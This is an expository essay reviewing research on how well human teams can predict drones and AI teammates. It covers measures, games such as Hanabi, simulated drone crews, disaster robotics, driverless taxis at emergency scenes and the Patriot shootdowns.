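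### Corrections, takeovers and unprompted help

People's actions can show what they expect, so researchers don't have to interrupt them to ask. A researcher can record how often a firefighter corrects a drone, takes over its controls, moves out of its way or sends it information it has not requested. The usual measures are counts, rates per hour and reaction times.

The number of takeovers is hard to interpret on its own, because the same count can reflect very good or very poor prediction. A firefighter may take the controls because the drone did something she didn't expect, or because she correctly foresees that it is about to hit a cable. If she rarely takes over, she may know what the drone will do, but she might also trust it too much or be busy with a casualty. If researchers can rerun the drone's software in simulation from the moment of each takeover, they can see what it would have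 done. If it would have stopped safely in 15 of 20 takeovers, that would suggest she expects it to be more dangerous than it is.

Corrections are also an imperfect measure of predictability. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) studies how people correct a robot they supervise, and separates the effect of the robot's past competence from that of its current movement. This distinction is useful because a firefighter who has seen a drone fail may correct it more often even when she knows what it will do next.

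Unprompted help is better evidence of anticipation than help given on request, because people can only offer it in time if they have foreseen the need. Researchers on human teams often use an "anticipation ratio", which is the number of messages that pass on information divided by the number that request it. If a crew passes on 12 pieces of information and makes 4 requests, the ratio is 3. But a drone that sends 40 pictures nobody needs will also have a high ratio, even though it makes its teammates' work harder, so researchers also have to check whether the information was useful and arrived in time.

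Researchers should also count the help people give the drone separately from the help it gives them, because a combined total could hide the fact that only the people on a team anticipate anything.

### The rhythm of team communication

Cooke and colleagues argue that team skill lies in interaction. If they are right, researchers should look for predictability in the pattern of a team's messages. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, reviews several ways to do this. Analysts can sort messages by content, map who talks to whom, study people's voices or use a computer to find patterns in the conversation.

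Recurrence analysis looks for patterns that repeat over time. A researcher divides a mission into short periods, often one minute long, and records who sent a message in each. The researcher then draws a grid with the same periods along both sides and marks every square where the two periods match. If a sequence of messages repeats, the marked squares form a diagonal line. The main score, called determinism, is the share of marked squares that lie on diagonal lines of at least some minimum length. The squares that compare each period with itself do not count.

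Consider six minutes in which only one teammate sends messages at a time:

- Crew 1: officer, firefighter, drone, officer, firefighter, drone
- Crew 2: officer, firefighter, drone, drone, firefighter, officer

In both crews, each teammate is active in two of the six minutes, so each crew has three matching pairs of minutes, and a simple count of messages would show no difference between the crews. In crew 1, minutes 1, 2 and 3 match minutes 4, 5 and 6 respectively. These matches form an unbroken diagonal, so determinism is 100 per cent. In crew 2, minutes 1, 2 and 3 match minutes 6, 5 and 4 respectively. No sequence repeats in the same order, so determinism is zero.

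Determinism here describes how regular the communication is, not whether the drone's software is deterministic. The firefighters may not have noticed the pattern, because a computer can find a rhythm over forty minutes that no firefighter could use to predict the next message. An analysis based only on timing ignores content, so a crew that repeats a useful report may get the same score as one that keeps asking the same unanswered question.

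High regularity may be a bad sign. If a drone communicates only when someone addresses it, the crew may settle into a steady pattern of questions and answers. That would look predictable in the grid, even though the crew would be asking questions because they couldn't anticipate the drone. Baker and colleagues describe a tool for recording who sends and receives each message during a mission. An observer can combine this record with written comments, which could help distinguish a good routine from one the crew is stuck in.

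### Rating scales

Rating scales are inexpensive and easy to use. After working with a machine, people rate how much they agree with a series of statements, and the researcher averages their answers. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good scale takes a lot of care to develop but may reveal little about how well people predict the machine's behavior.

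Two questionnaires were developed and tested in three studies with 409 participants in total. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how well a partner seemed to cooperate during a task, and draws on the same theory of joint activity as Klein and colleagues' account. The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether people felt that they and the partner were a team. People answer both on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 6 (complete agreement).

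In the first study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, an agent that followed rules taken from human play, and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot that differed in how well they served the user's goal. In the third, 133 electric car drivers rated a Tesla trip planner on only the cooperativity scale, because the planner has little agency.

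Ratings on the cooperativity scale differed clearly among the three Hanabi partners, averaging 4.1 for the human, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learning agent. The scale also had a high average internal consistency of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum, meaning that people who gave a high answer to one item tended to give high answers to the others.

Only one of the 14 items in the final version directly concerns predictability. In that item, people report whether they felt that "it was predictable how the agent would react in different situations". If someone's answer to it dropped from 6 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, their overall score would fall by only about 0.36 points. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of predictability, even if it measures perceived cooperation well.

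On the single item about predictability, people gave the human partner and the rule-based agent the same average rating, 3.7, and the learning agent 2.3. Yet they rated the human more dependable than the rule-based agent, at 4.4 against 4.0. Apparently, people can regard a partner as more dependable without finding it easier to predict. But a single item is weak support for a strong conclusion. People also learned whether their partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire, so some may have rated the human according to their beliefs about people in general.

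The scale also correlated strongly with other ratings of the partner. The average correlation was 0.74 with perceived competence, 0.66 with trustworthiness and 0.68 with a questionnaire on how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seemed. Attig and colleagues expected these correlations, but acknowledge that answering everything in one session may have strengthened them. For example, a person who has just lost a game may rate the partner poorly on everything.

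The teaming scale has no item about predictability. Answers to its items about the person's own contribution also suggest that self-reports can be unreliable. People rated themselves 4.5 on average with the human, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learning agent, although they rated these partners very differently. Attig and colleagues suggest that such answers may reflect a stable, favourable view of oneself more than what happened in the game. Hanabi also forces players to cooperate, so their contributions may have varied little.

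### Feeling able to predict and predicting correctly

None of the three studies tested whether participants could forecast their partner's next action. The validation therefore supports the scales as measures of how people experience cooperation, but it doesn't establish that someone who calls an agent predictable can predict it. Attig and colleagues leave it to future research to compare the scales with objective results, such as performance and error rates, and with behaviour, such as how often people override an AI's suggestions. Even those comparisons would not show whether people can predict their partner, since a pair can perform well when one partner makes up for the other.

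Drone A shows how people can feel sure what a machine will do and still forecast its behaviour badly. The crew gave climbing a probability of 0.1, which left 0.9 for the other actions combined. If they gave most of that to turning back, they may have felt quite sure what the drone would do, and could have rated it 5 out of 6 for predictability just before it climbed. Conversely, people who can't explain a machine's behaviour may doubt forecasts that turn out to be right.

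A study can check whether people predict a drone's behaviour as well as they think they do by recording their forecast, how confident they are in it and what the drone then does. If people say they are 90 per cent sure, they should be right about nine times out of ten. A firefighter who underestimates her ability to predict the drone will waste time waiting for it to pass. If she overestimates it, she may walk into the drone's path.

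## Does a more predictable machine make a better team?

A drone that firefighters find easy to predict may also be simpler, slower or more familiar than other drones. If a crew works well with it, any of those differences could be the reason. To isolate the effect of predictability, researchers need to compare machines that do the job equally well on their own, and they have rarely done so.

### Aiming agents with consistent and random errors

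*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, played a video game where they defended cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed a crosshair at the missiles. The player could take over the aiming at any time, and only the player could fire. Each person played three 90-second rounds with each agent. A missile appeared every four seconds in the easiest round and every second in the hardest.

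Playing alone in simulations, two reliable agents hit about 70 per cent of the missiles and two unreliable agents hit about 30 per cent. In each pair, one agent made consistent errors and the other made random ones. The consistent agent always missed on the same side, for example above and to the right, though not always by the same distance. The researchers tuned the agents so that the two in each pair did not differ significantly when they played alone. People also played without an agent and with a perfect one.

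The paper's method section at one point swaps the names of the reliable and unreliable agents, but its results tables label them consistently:

| | Missiles destroyed | Seconds of player control per round | Workload rating | Trust rating (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| Reliable, consistent errors | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, random errors | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
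| Unreliable, consistent errors | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, random errors | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect agent | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

When the agent was reliable, consistent errors helped on every measure. Players destroyed more missiles, spent half as long correcting the aim, found the work easier and trusted the agent more. When the agent was unreliable, consistency made little difference. Players reported a slightly lower workload with the consistent agent, but they trusted both unreliable agents equally little and did no better with either than on their own. They controlled the crosshair for about as long as they did without an agent, which suggests that they largely stopped using its help.

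By a rough calculation, making a fairly good agent's errors consistent helped the team in this game about as much as raising the agent's solo hit rate by 12 percentage points would have. Players destroyed 72 per cent of missiles with the random agent that hit 70 per cent alone, and 98 per cent with the perfect agent. If the perfect agent would have hit every missile alone, and the team's score rises at a constant rate between those two points, a random agent would have to hit about 82 per cent alone to match the team score of the reliable, consistent one.

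### Foresight or easy correction?

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that players could compensate better for errors they could predict. But a player can compensate in two ways for an agent that always aims too high and too far right. The player can expect the error and start moving the crosshair down and to the left before the agent has finished aiming, or wait to see where the crosshair ends up and then make the same practised correction. Players could wait in this game because they could see the crosshair and decide when to fire.

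The experiment can't show whether players benefited from foreseeing the consistent agent's errors or from repeating one practised movement, because nobody asked them where the agent would aim next. Either could explain the shorter control time. A follow-up could test this by showing players an arrow in the direction of the random agent's next error. If foresight produced the benefit, the arrow should remove most of the consistent agent's advantage. If repetition did, much of the advantage should remain, because players paired with the random agent would still have to correct in a new direction each time.

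An operator with a joystick can see a drone drifting left and steer it back, so she benefits when its errors are easy to correct. A firefighter in the stairwell has no controls and has to know where the drone will go before it gets there. If the players' advantage came only from easy correction, we can't conclude much about the firefighter from their result.

There are other reasons for caution. Finding no significant difference between two agents doesn't prove they were equally good. Each agent's pattern of behavior also stayed the same throughout, so players never had to deal with a predictable agent that changed. And the players were, on average, inclined to rely on automation.

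### Hanabi partners with the same score

People can strongly prefer one partner to another even when both lead to similar results. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with two agents. One followed rules written by a programmer, and the other had learned through training designed to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The players didn't know which agent was which.

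Siu and colleagues found no statistical difference in scores between the learned agent and the rule-based one, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and felt negative about it even when the team scored well. This suggests that an unpredictable partner can be unpleasant to work with without noticeably harming the result. But the agents differed in many ways, and the rule-based one used common human conventions. Players may have preferred it because its hints were familiar, because its mistakes made sense, or because they could tell what it would do next.

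In 2025, Siu and colleagues calculated entropy and other measures for Hanabi agents and tested which of those measures matched people's opinions. Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements about the partnership, and the researchers added up these scores to make a teamwork rating. The analysis left out the first game with each agent.

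The score people achieved with an agent only weakly predicted this rating. The correlation was 0.35 across all eight agents, but 0.20 without the agent that moved at random, which almost everyone would probably dislike. A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in ratings.

Agents that used a wider variety of moves received better ratings, with a correlation of 0.30 when the random agent was left out. Variety was measured by action entropy, which pools every situation in the game, so an agent can score high and still be easy to predict in each situation. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people liked unpredictable partners. Siu and colleagues interpret it as a preference for partners with a wider range of play, and suggest that people might want repetitive, predictable partners in other work, such as manufacturing.

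The evidence for this correlation is also weaker than it would seem from the number of participants. Each agent had one average entropy value, so the correlation rests on seven values, which ranged only from 2.56 to 2.82. One or two popular agents could account for much of it. The agents also differed in skill, training and how long their games lasted.

Teamwork ratings tended to be lower when agents made more visibly irrational moves. The clearest example was discarding a card that the agent had enough information to identify as playable, which correlated at −0.20 with the rating. Based on the fitted line, making this mistake one percentage point more often would lower the rating by about 9 points, roughly a quarter of the scale. However, apart from the random agent, no agent made it in more than about half a per cent of its moves, so the 9-point figure is an extrapolation.

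Participants could also press a button when they thought their partner's last move was questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43 per cent followed a card that the agent knew was unplayable. Of those made after a discard, only 13 per cent followed a card that the agent knew it could have played. Many of the other presses may have followed moves that had a purpose the person couldn't see. A partner therefore needs to avoid moves that look senseless to its teammate, even if they have a purpose, as well as moves that really are senseless.

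People in the study didn't always dislike learned agents, and some of the best-rated ones were trained with "off-belief" learning. At its most basic level, this method trains an agent to act on information from the game itself instead of on private conventions. A stranger can take such an agent's hints at face value, which may make the agent easier to understand and predict.

None of these results isolate the effect of predictability. Only one of the six statements in the teamwork rating was about predictability, and others covered trust, good teamwork and understanding each other's intentions. At the end of the session, participants also said which of their two agents was more predictable, but the researchers combined that answer with six others. In the more recent Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues, the human, rule-based and learned partners also differed in many ways besides predictability.

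### Changing what people know about the same agent

Because predictability depends on the observer, researchers can change it without changing the machine. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) did something close to this in *Controllable Complementarity*, using a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two partners share a kitchen. They trained an agent with settings that encouraged or discouraged delivering dishes or putting onions in pots. The screen showed the agent's settings in only some of the rounds.

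After each round, the 116 participants rated their agent partner on a 21-step scale. After adjusting for differences in score and settings, people rated the agent 1.8 points more predictable when they could see its settings. Effectiveness ratings rose by only 0.4 points and enjoyment ratings by 0.2, and neither change was statistically significant. When people could choose the settings, they did rate the agent more effective and enjoyable.

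This suggests that feeling able to predict a partner isn't enough to make people value it more. But the analysis doesn't show whether seeing the settings helped teams deliver more soup. It compares ratings at equal scores, so it would leave out any benefit that came from scoring better. It also relies on people's own sense of predictability and doesn't test whether they could predict the agent's next move.

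McDonald and Gonzalez write that little empirical work has examined how an agent's predictability affects a team's results or people's experience of it. A stronger test would train one crew with a drone and another crew, for just as long, with a drone that behaves differently. Both crews would then work with the first drone. Its skill and software would be the same for both, so any difference between the crews would come from what they expected. The researchers would still have to check how well each crew predicted the drone's behavior, since training might also teach the crews other useful things.

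### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

The games above have two players and last a few minutes. Nancy Cooke's research group has run longer experiments with crews of three who fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. A navigator tells the pilot where to go, the pilot and photographer agree on altitude and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good enough. The three communicate only by text. Each mission lasts 40 minutes, and the researchers introduce unexpected problems in some of them.

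In the first of three experiments, every pilot was a randomly chosen participant, but some navigators and photographers believed that their pilot was a synthetic agent. Those crews planned less and were less efficient at photographing targets, although they reported a lower workload and liked the pilot more. Their communication was also more regular. Determinism, a recurrence measure of this regularity, was 78 per cent in one such crew and 46 per cent in a crew that knew its pilot was human. More regular communication was associated with lower efficiency, especially in the crews that believed their pilot was synthetic.

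The crews' beliefs alone had therefore changed how they worked. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) similarly reports that teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams, even though a human expert was controlling it. The gap grew as the task became harder. When a real machine does worse than a human teammate, part of the difference may come from people's expectations of machines in general.

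The second experiment used an actual synthetic pilot, a program based on a model of human thinking. Ten crews flew with it, ten with a randomly chosen human pilot, and ten with an experimenter trained to coordinate well.

| Pilot | Pattern of communication | Overall team performance | Efficiency at targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic agent | Rigid | Lower | Lowest |
| Randomly chosen person | Unstable | Lower | Middle |
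| Trained experimenter | In between | Highest | Highest |

Crews with the synthetic pilot overcame unexpected problems about as well as crews with an ordinary participant, and both did worse than crews with the trained experimenter. The researchers conclude that coordination works best when it is neither too rigid nor too loose. A crew needs enough routine for its members to know what comes next, but must be able to break it when something goes wrong.

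That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the synthetic pilot was too predictable. The pilot could ask for what it needed but was poor at recognizing in time what its teammates needed. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) note in their review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, that crews with the synthetic pilot tended to send each other less information unprompted. The rigid rhythm may therefore have come from the pilot's failure to anticipate its teammates' needs rather than from its predictability. The trained experimenter also knew more about coordination than the other pilots, so the better results can't be credited to the rhythm alone.

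In the third experiment, a trained experimenter secretly imitated the synthetic pilot over ten missions, in two sessions a week or two apart. The researchers introduced display errors, failures of the supposed agent and, in the last mission, a cyber-attack. Over time, crews sent more information unprompted and made fewer requests. They got better at overcoming the display errors but worse at overcoming the agent's failures, and most did poorly against the attack.

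Crews that coordinated more flexibly overcame more of the failures. The members of one crew that overcame all three types of failure in the final mission communicated more during each failure. In a less successful crew, the navigator sent no messages while the agent was failing. This fits the earlier finding that teams cope better with surprises after practising different ways of interacting. But the researchers did not assign crews to be flexible or rigid, so more capable crews may have been better at both coordinating flexibly and overcoming failures.

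A more predictable pilot might have made this flexibility easier. If the photographer knows exactly what the pilot will do after receiving a correct altitude, she can focus on the faulty display. A routine that continued after it no longer suited the situation seems to have hurt these crews.

### The cost in performance

Making a machine easier to predict can mean giving up some of its ability. In McDonald and Gonzalez's study, participants chose a partner for the final round on each kitchen layout, and those who picked the controllable one could choose its settings. The researchers reasoned that an agent would be more predictable if it were encouraged to do one job and discouraged from doing the other. In three of the five kitchens, participants favoured such settings even though other settings scored as well or better.

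People may have accepted this for the sake of predictability, even though they earned a bonus for each dish. But they may also have wanted a clear division of labour, or not known which settings scored best. In a fourth kitchen, where the agent had to do all the cooking and delivering, most people encouraged it to do both.

A machine that acts like its human teammate can also be less helpful than one that makes up for that person's weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a Hanabi agent that won a contest with 21 human players. Kantack built a model that matched his own choices in 64 per cent of recorded decisions, then trained an agent to score well with that model as its partner. This agent discarded more often than the model, so its partner could discard less, and it put more weight on telling its partner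 which cards were safe to play. It averaged 16.5 points with people, about 4 more than the off-belief agent in the contest.

A machine can behave unlike a person and still be predictable. A player could soon learn, for example, that Kantack's agent discards a lot. Some odd behaviour also doesn't matter to a partner. Lyons and colleagues describe a learned agent that spins its spacecraft as it flies, for no obvious purpose, but the spinning doesn't stop a human partner from shooting at the target. Designers may therefore be able to keep much of a machine's ability if they make it predictable only in the actions that affect its teammates.

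Whether the remaining loss is worthwhile depends on how much time the team spends adjusting to the machine. Suppose a drone can search its share of a building in 9 minutes by an unpredictable route or in 12 minutes by a fixed one, and the firefighters need 12 minutes for their own share. If the unpredictable route makes them stop eight times for 30 seconds each, the whole search takes 16 minutes instead of 12. If they work on another floor and never have to stop, the search takes 12 minutes with either route, but the unpredictable one frees the drone for another job 3 minutes sooner.

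### Complacency and rigid behaviour

People may stop checking a partner that has behaved as expected for long enough. Daronnat and colleagues cite research on coordination problems in which agents with up to 30 per cent lower accuracy could improve joint performance by keeping people from becoming complacent. Their own game provides little evidence about complacency, because they required players to fire every shot partly to prevent it.

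Their results suggest that predictability alone doesn't make people complacent. Players gave the unreliable agent with consistent errors a trust rating of only 2.2 and spent as long correcting its aim as they would have spent aiming alone. The greater danger is probably a machine that is both predictable and reliable, because people have less reason to watch it. Researchers could test this by letting players get used to such an agent and then reversing the direction of its errors without warning. Players who had stopped watching would make the old correction and miss by more than if they had not corrected the aim at all.

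A machine can also be easy to predict because it does the same thing whatever happens. Lyons and colleagues argue that this kind of automation works well for simple, repeatable, low-risk tasks, but may lose its benefits when a task is complex and changing, because it can't handle situations outside its programming. For example, a drone that always leaves by the same window is helpful while that window is clear. If fire reaches the window, the crew may correctly predict that the drone will fly into the flames, but they could still lose their only thermal camera with it.

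Alternatively, the drone could follow a rule that the crew knows, such as leaving by the nearest exit below a certain temperature. Its route would vary with the fire, but anyone who knew the rule and the temperatures could predict it. This keeps some flexibility but requires more common ground. A firefighter who doesn't know which exits are hot will find this drone harder to predict than the one that always uses the same window.

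### Predictability to an opponent

In security work and war, an opponent may also be trying to predict the machine. The experiments described here provide little evidence about this danger. The missiles in the aiming game flew at a fixed speed and angle, and Hanabi and Overcooked have no opponents. The simulated drone crews faced a cyber-attack, but the published results don't show whether a more predictable pilot would have made the attack worse.

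In a hypothetical example, a drone guards two doors but can watch only one at a time. If it switches between them every minute, an intruder who has watched it can always choose the unguarded door. If it chooses a door at random each minute, the intruder can only guess and will meet the drone half the time, but a human guard who needs to meet the drone at a door can also only guess.

The team can avoid this by choosing the random schedule in advance and keeping it secret. The guard then knows which door the drone will watch at 10:14, but the intruder doesn't. This works only while the schedule stays secret and the drone can keep to it. If the drone has to react to something unexpected, it must tell the guard about the change without revealing it to the intruder.

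## Why is unpredictability especially dangerous in disaster response?

When an agent aimed badly in the missile game, the player lost some points and soon had another missile to shoot at. Errors in an emergency are harder to recover from. On the night of 14 May 2018, a drone team was surveying the area around Kilauea, an erupting volcano in Hawaii, with a new thermal camera. The pilot had not flown that model of drone for over a month. Power lines surrounded the small landing zone, the explosions were deafening, and the team had to wear gas masks. On the second flight, electromagnetic interference disturbed the drone's compass and motion sensor, and it began to change direction at random. The pilot completed the mission but had to work harder to navigate.

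The team came from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, directed by the roboticist Robin Murphy. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy lists five things that can change and make a robot's use unfamiliar: the robot, its mission, its surroundings, the people using it, or those people's surroundings. By her count, four of the five had changed that night. A trial on a quiet airfield can be unfamiliar in the same ways, but Murphy argues that an emergency also always reduces people's capacity to cope. Responders may sleep only in three-hour naps, and the Kilauea team once worked for more than 24 hours.

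People also need time to work out why a machine has surprised them. The 737 crew whose aircraft stayed level when it should have descended had time to think and found the cause. A firefighter who meets a drone on a staircase has a second or two, and the men at Mann Gulch had little longer to make sense of their foreman's fire. Asking someone is often quicker, but masks muffle speech and disasters knock out radio masts.

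Disaster sites also differ from the places where engineers train and test robots. In Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used in disasters like the Florida condo collapse*, Murphy says a robot may cross a concrete floor, then shag carpet, then concrete crushed to sand, which sprinklers and sewage turn to mud. Every disaster she has been at has involved some surprise related to perception.

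The people may be new to one another too. After Hurricane Michael struck Florida in October 2018, five of the drone pilots had never flown with Murphy's group. One squad set its drone to map an area that overlapped its neighbours', and both drones flew there at the same time and altitude. The neighbours saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned their mission. They had open sky to move into, but people sharing a stairwell with a drone have almost no room. Responders also can't undo some of their actions. Once a crew has left a building because a drone reported it empty, an officer can't recall them, although she can send the drone upstairs again.

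### Twenty handovers

A small chance of surprise adds up when people and machines repeatedly hand work to each other. *There is No "AI" in Teams* (Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical storm rescue team made up of a driver, a navigator, a medical responder, a drone with thermal sensors and a robotic ground vehicle. The team searches for victims, checks their condition, decides who needs immediate evacuation and reports to a command centre. Suppose the team finds five casualties, and each one requires four handovers of information or control between a person and a machine. There are then 20 handovers in which a surprise could occur.

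If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a surprise, the chance of getting through all 20 without one is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent

If the chance at each handover is 1 per cent, it is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent

To have a 95 per cent chance of no surprises, the team would need a machine that surprised it at only about one handover in 390. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for a rescue team.

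The assumption of independence matters as much as the rate. A software bug or a power cut can affect every handover at once. Suppose that such a fault is present in 10 per cent of missions, and nothing else ever surprises the team:

| | Missions with no surprise | Average surprises per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% at each handover | 12% | 2 |
| Independent, 1% at each handover | 82% | 0.2 |
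| One shared fault, in 10% of missions | 90% | 2 |

The shared fault causes as many surprises on average as the independent 10 per cent, but they all occur in the same missions, 20 in each. A team could fly nine missions without a surprise and conclude that its drone was very predictable.

The harm an autonomous system does by surprising its teammates depends on how closely one job follows another. Suppose a mapping drone does something unexpected and sorting it out takes three minutes. If the map was due five minutes before anybody needed it, the delay affects nobody else. But if a stretcher party is waiting on the stairs for the map, the party uses up three minutes of air, the ambulance leaves three minutes late and the next casualty waits longer. The sociologist Charles Perrow called this close dependence between jobs "tight coupling".

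With two surprises in an average mission, a tightly linked chain of 20 handovers would finish six minutes late on average. Adding three minutes of slack to every handover would absorb nearly all of this delay but lengthen the plan by an hour. A single reserve of nine minutes at the end would cover the delays in about 87 per cent of missions, but it would protect only the finishing time, and the stretcher party would still run short of air halfway through. Spare people and equipment can provide slack without lengthening the plan, but disasters tend to leave crews short of both.

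### How robots fail at disasters

Murphy has collected the best-known data on robots at disasters. In the interview *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, she says her book on the subject covers 34 disasters and 13 "terminal" failures, in which a robot failed and the mission had to stop. She attributes about 51 per cent of failures to human error, but on closer analysis she blames the designer. That percentage probably includes less serious failures too, because no whole number out of 13 comes to 51 per cent.

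"Human error" can cover more than a failure to predict the machine, as records from Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida on 28 September 2022, show. Nine squads of experienced drone pilots from several agencies flew under a state task force. Each morning, the task force leader turned the incident commander's requests into missions. The squads flew all day and brought back their pictures and video in the late afternoon, in time for the commander's evening planning.

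Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, examined the logs of the first four days. The squads completed 30 of 34 missions, but the logs contained 51 human errors, and only three missions had none. In three of the four failed missions, a bug in the software that flew the drone and collected the data left the squad with no usable data. The study counts these as human errors because each squad could have flown again with different software but didn't. In the fourth, the squad forgot to start recording and didn't notice when checking the data after the flight.

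Better prediction of the machine could have saved three missions, because squads that had known about the bug might have chosen the other software from the start. But most of the errors had little to do with the drones' behaviour. In 27 missions, squads handed in files with the wrong names, although they had trained on the procedure and carried a note of the correct format. Two data managers had to identify and rename each file, which delayed the results for the evening planning. Most of the surprises they dealt with came from other people, because the agencies had different habits at home.

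The logs list about as many errors for autonomous flight (26) as for manual flight (25), but only 4 of the autonomous-flight errors involved configuring or controlling the drone, compared with 12 of the manual-flight errors. Many surprises in the air may be missing from the logs, though, because the data managers recorded most of the errors from the files they received, and tired pilots objected to being questioned. If a drone startled its pilot but still brought back good pictures, the incident might not have been recorded.

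A failure of prediction differs from a mechanical failure or a lost signal because a teammate who knew the machine better could have planned around its behavior. On 17 May at Kilauea, a drone on an autonomous mission hovered instead of climbing to take pictures. The pilot eventually found that an altitude limit left over from a flight on the US mainland was still in effect. The drone was following its settings, so this was a failure of prediction. The interference three days earlier was a physical fault, and the pilot could not have predicted which way the drone would turn next even with a better understanding of its software.

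When a drone's radio link breaks, the drone may hover, land or fly home, depending on its design. If the officer doesn't know which it will do, losing the link also means losing track of the drone.

### Emergency teams with AI members

Most research on human-AI teams takes place outside disaster settings, but *Working in a Heartbeat* (2025), a conference paper, considers AI teammates for search and rescue.

 

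McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate*, ran an experiment on a simpler emergency task, dispatching vehicles around a simulated city. Each team had three members, who handled police, fire and hazardous materials. A tanker collision, for example, needed a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, and the team lost points if the vehicles didn't arrive before the event expired. Sixty people recruited online played in teams of three humans, two humans and an AI agent, or one human and two agents. The agents didn't communicate with anyone.

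Teams with both people and agents scored higher than all-human teams, and teams made up only of agents scored highest. Yet people in the mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58 per cent lower than people in all-human teams. This is evidence that a team doesn't need to feel it understands its machines to do well in an emergency. But the agents were evidently good at the game, and their skill may have outweighed any confusion they caused. The simulation also left out most of what makes a surprise dangerous. A vehicle completed its job the moment it arrived, so nobody had to work in close quarters with an agent.

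### Driverless taxis at emergency scenes

Fire crews have to anticipate what driverless taxis will do when they turn up at a fire, even though the taxis aren't part of the crew. In June 2022 an officer commented on a San Francisco Fire Department incident report about Cruise's driverless cars, "These things are going to hurt someone." The department had been filing such reports as "Unusual Occurrence", but by June 2023 there were so many that it renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023).

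KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023) reports 55 episodes involving the cars in six months. In one, a Waymo car crept towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water, and police had to stop it and wait for the company to collect it. CTIF's *Self driving AI powered taxis keep interfering with fire scenes in California* lists another case, in which a car drove through emergency tape into a street with storm-damaged electrical wires. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told a meeting that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles". Later in August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was on its way to an emergency, and the company agreed to halve its fleet in the city (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*).

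These counts don't show how often crews have trouble with the driverless cars they meet. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists almost 600 reported unexpected stops of all kinds since driverless service began, and says this is probably a fraction of the real number. The companies did not disclose their own counts. But the city's busiest fire engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, so the recorded interference affected a very small share of the department's work.

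The problem continued as the fleets grew. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped at intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that hundreds of frozen cars could block responders after an earthquake. As in the handover example, the machines shared a fault, but this time it affected cars across a city. A crew that had safely passed these cars every day for a year would have had little warning of this failure.

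On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Waymo said the car was making a U-turn to clear the way. A police officer got in and drove the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The blockage lasted about two minutes, but the city had enough other responders that night that some reached the scene within 57 seconds. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that officials said the delay did not affect patients.

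An Austin police leader also complained that Waymo's cars often ignore officers' hand signals, contrary to what the company had told first responders (AI Directory, *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*). Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders. Such training tells officers what to expect, but if a car behaves differently, an officer may waste time signalling to it before trying something else.

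Remote staff can also be slow to help. During a fatal gas explosion in Dallas in 2026, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for over three minutes while a remote worker asked for an officer's identification, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). The company has good reason to check who is asking to move its car, but the check delays the crew in an emergency.

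A 2024 California law, AB 1777, addresses part of this problem. From July 2026, it allows emergency officials to send a company a message marking off an area, and gives the company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This should help keep cars away from a long fire. It would have done little for the ambulance in Austin, which got past the car in about two minutes.

### The Patriot shootdowns

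Combat has many of the same conditions as disaster response, and the best-documented case involves Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

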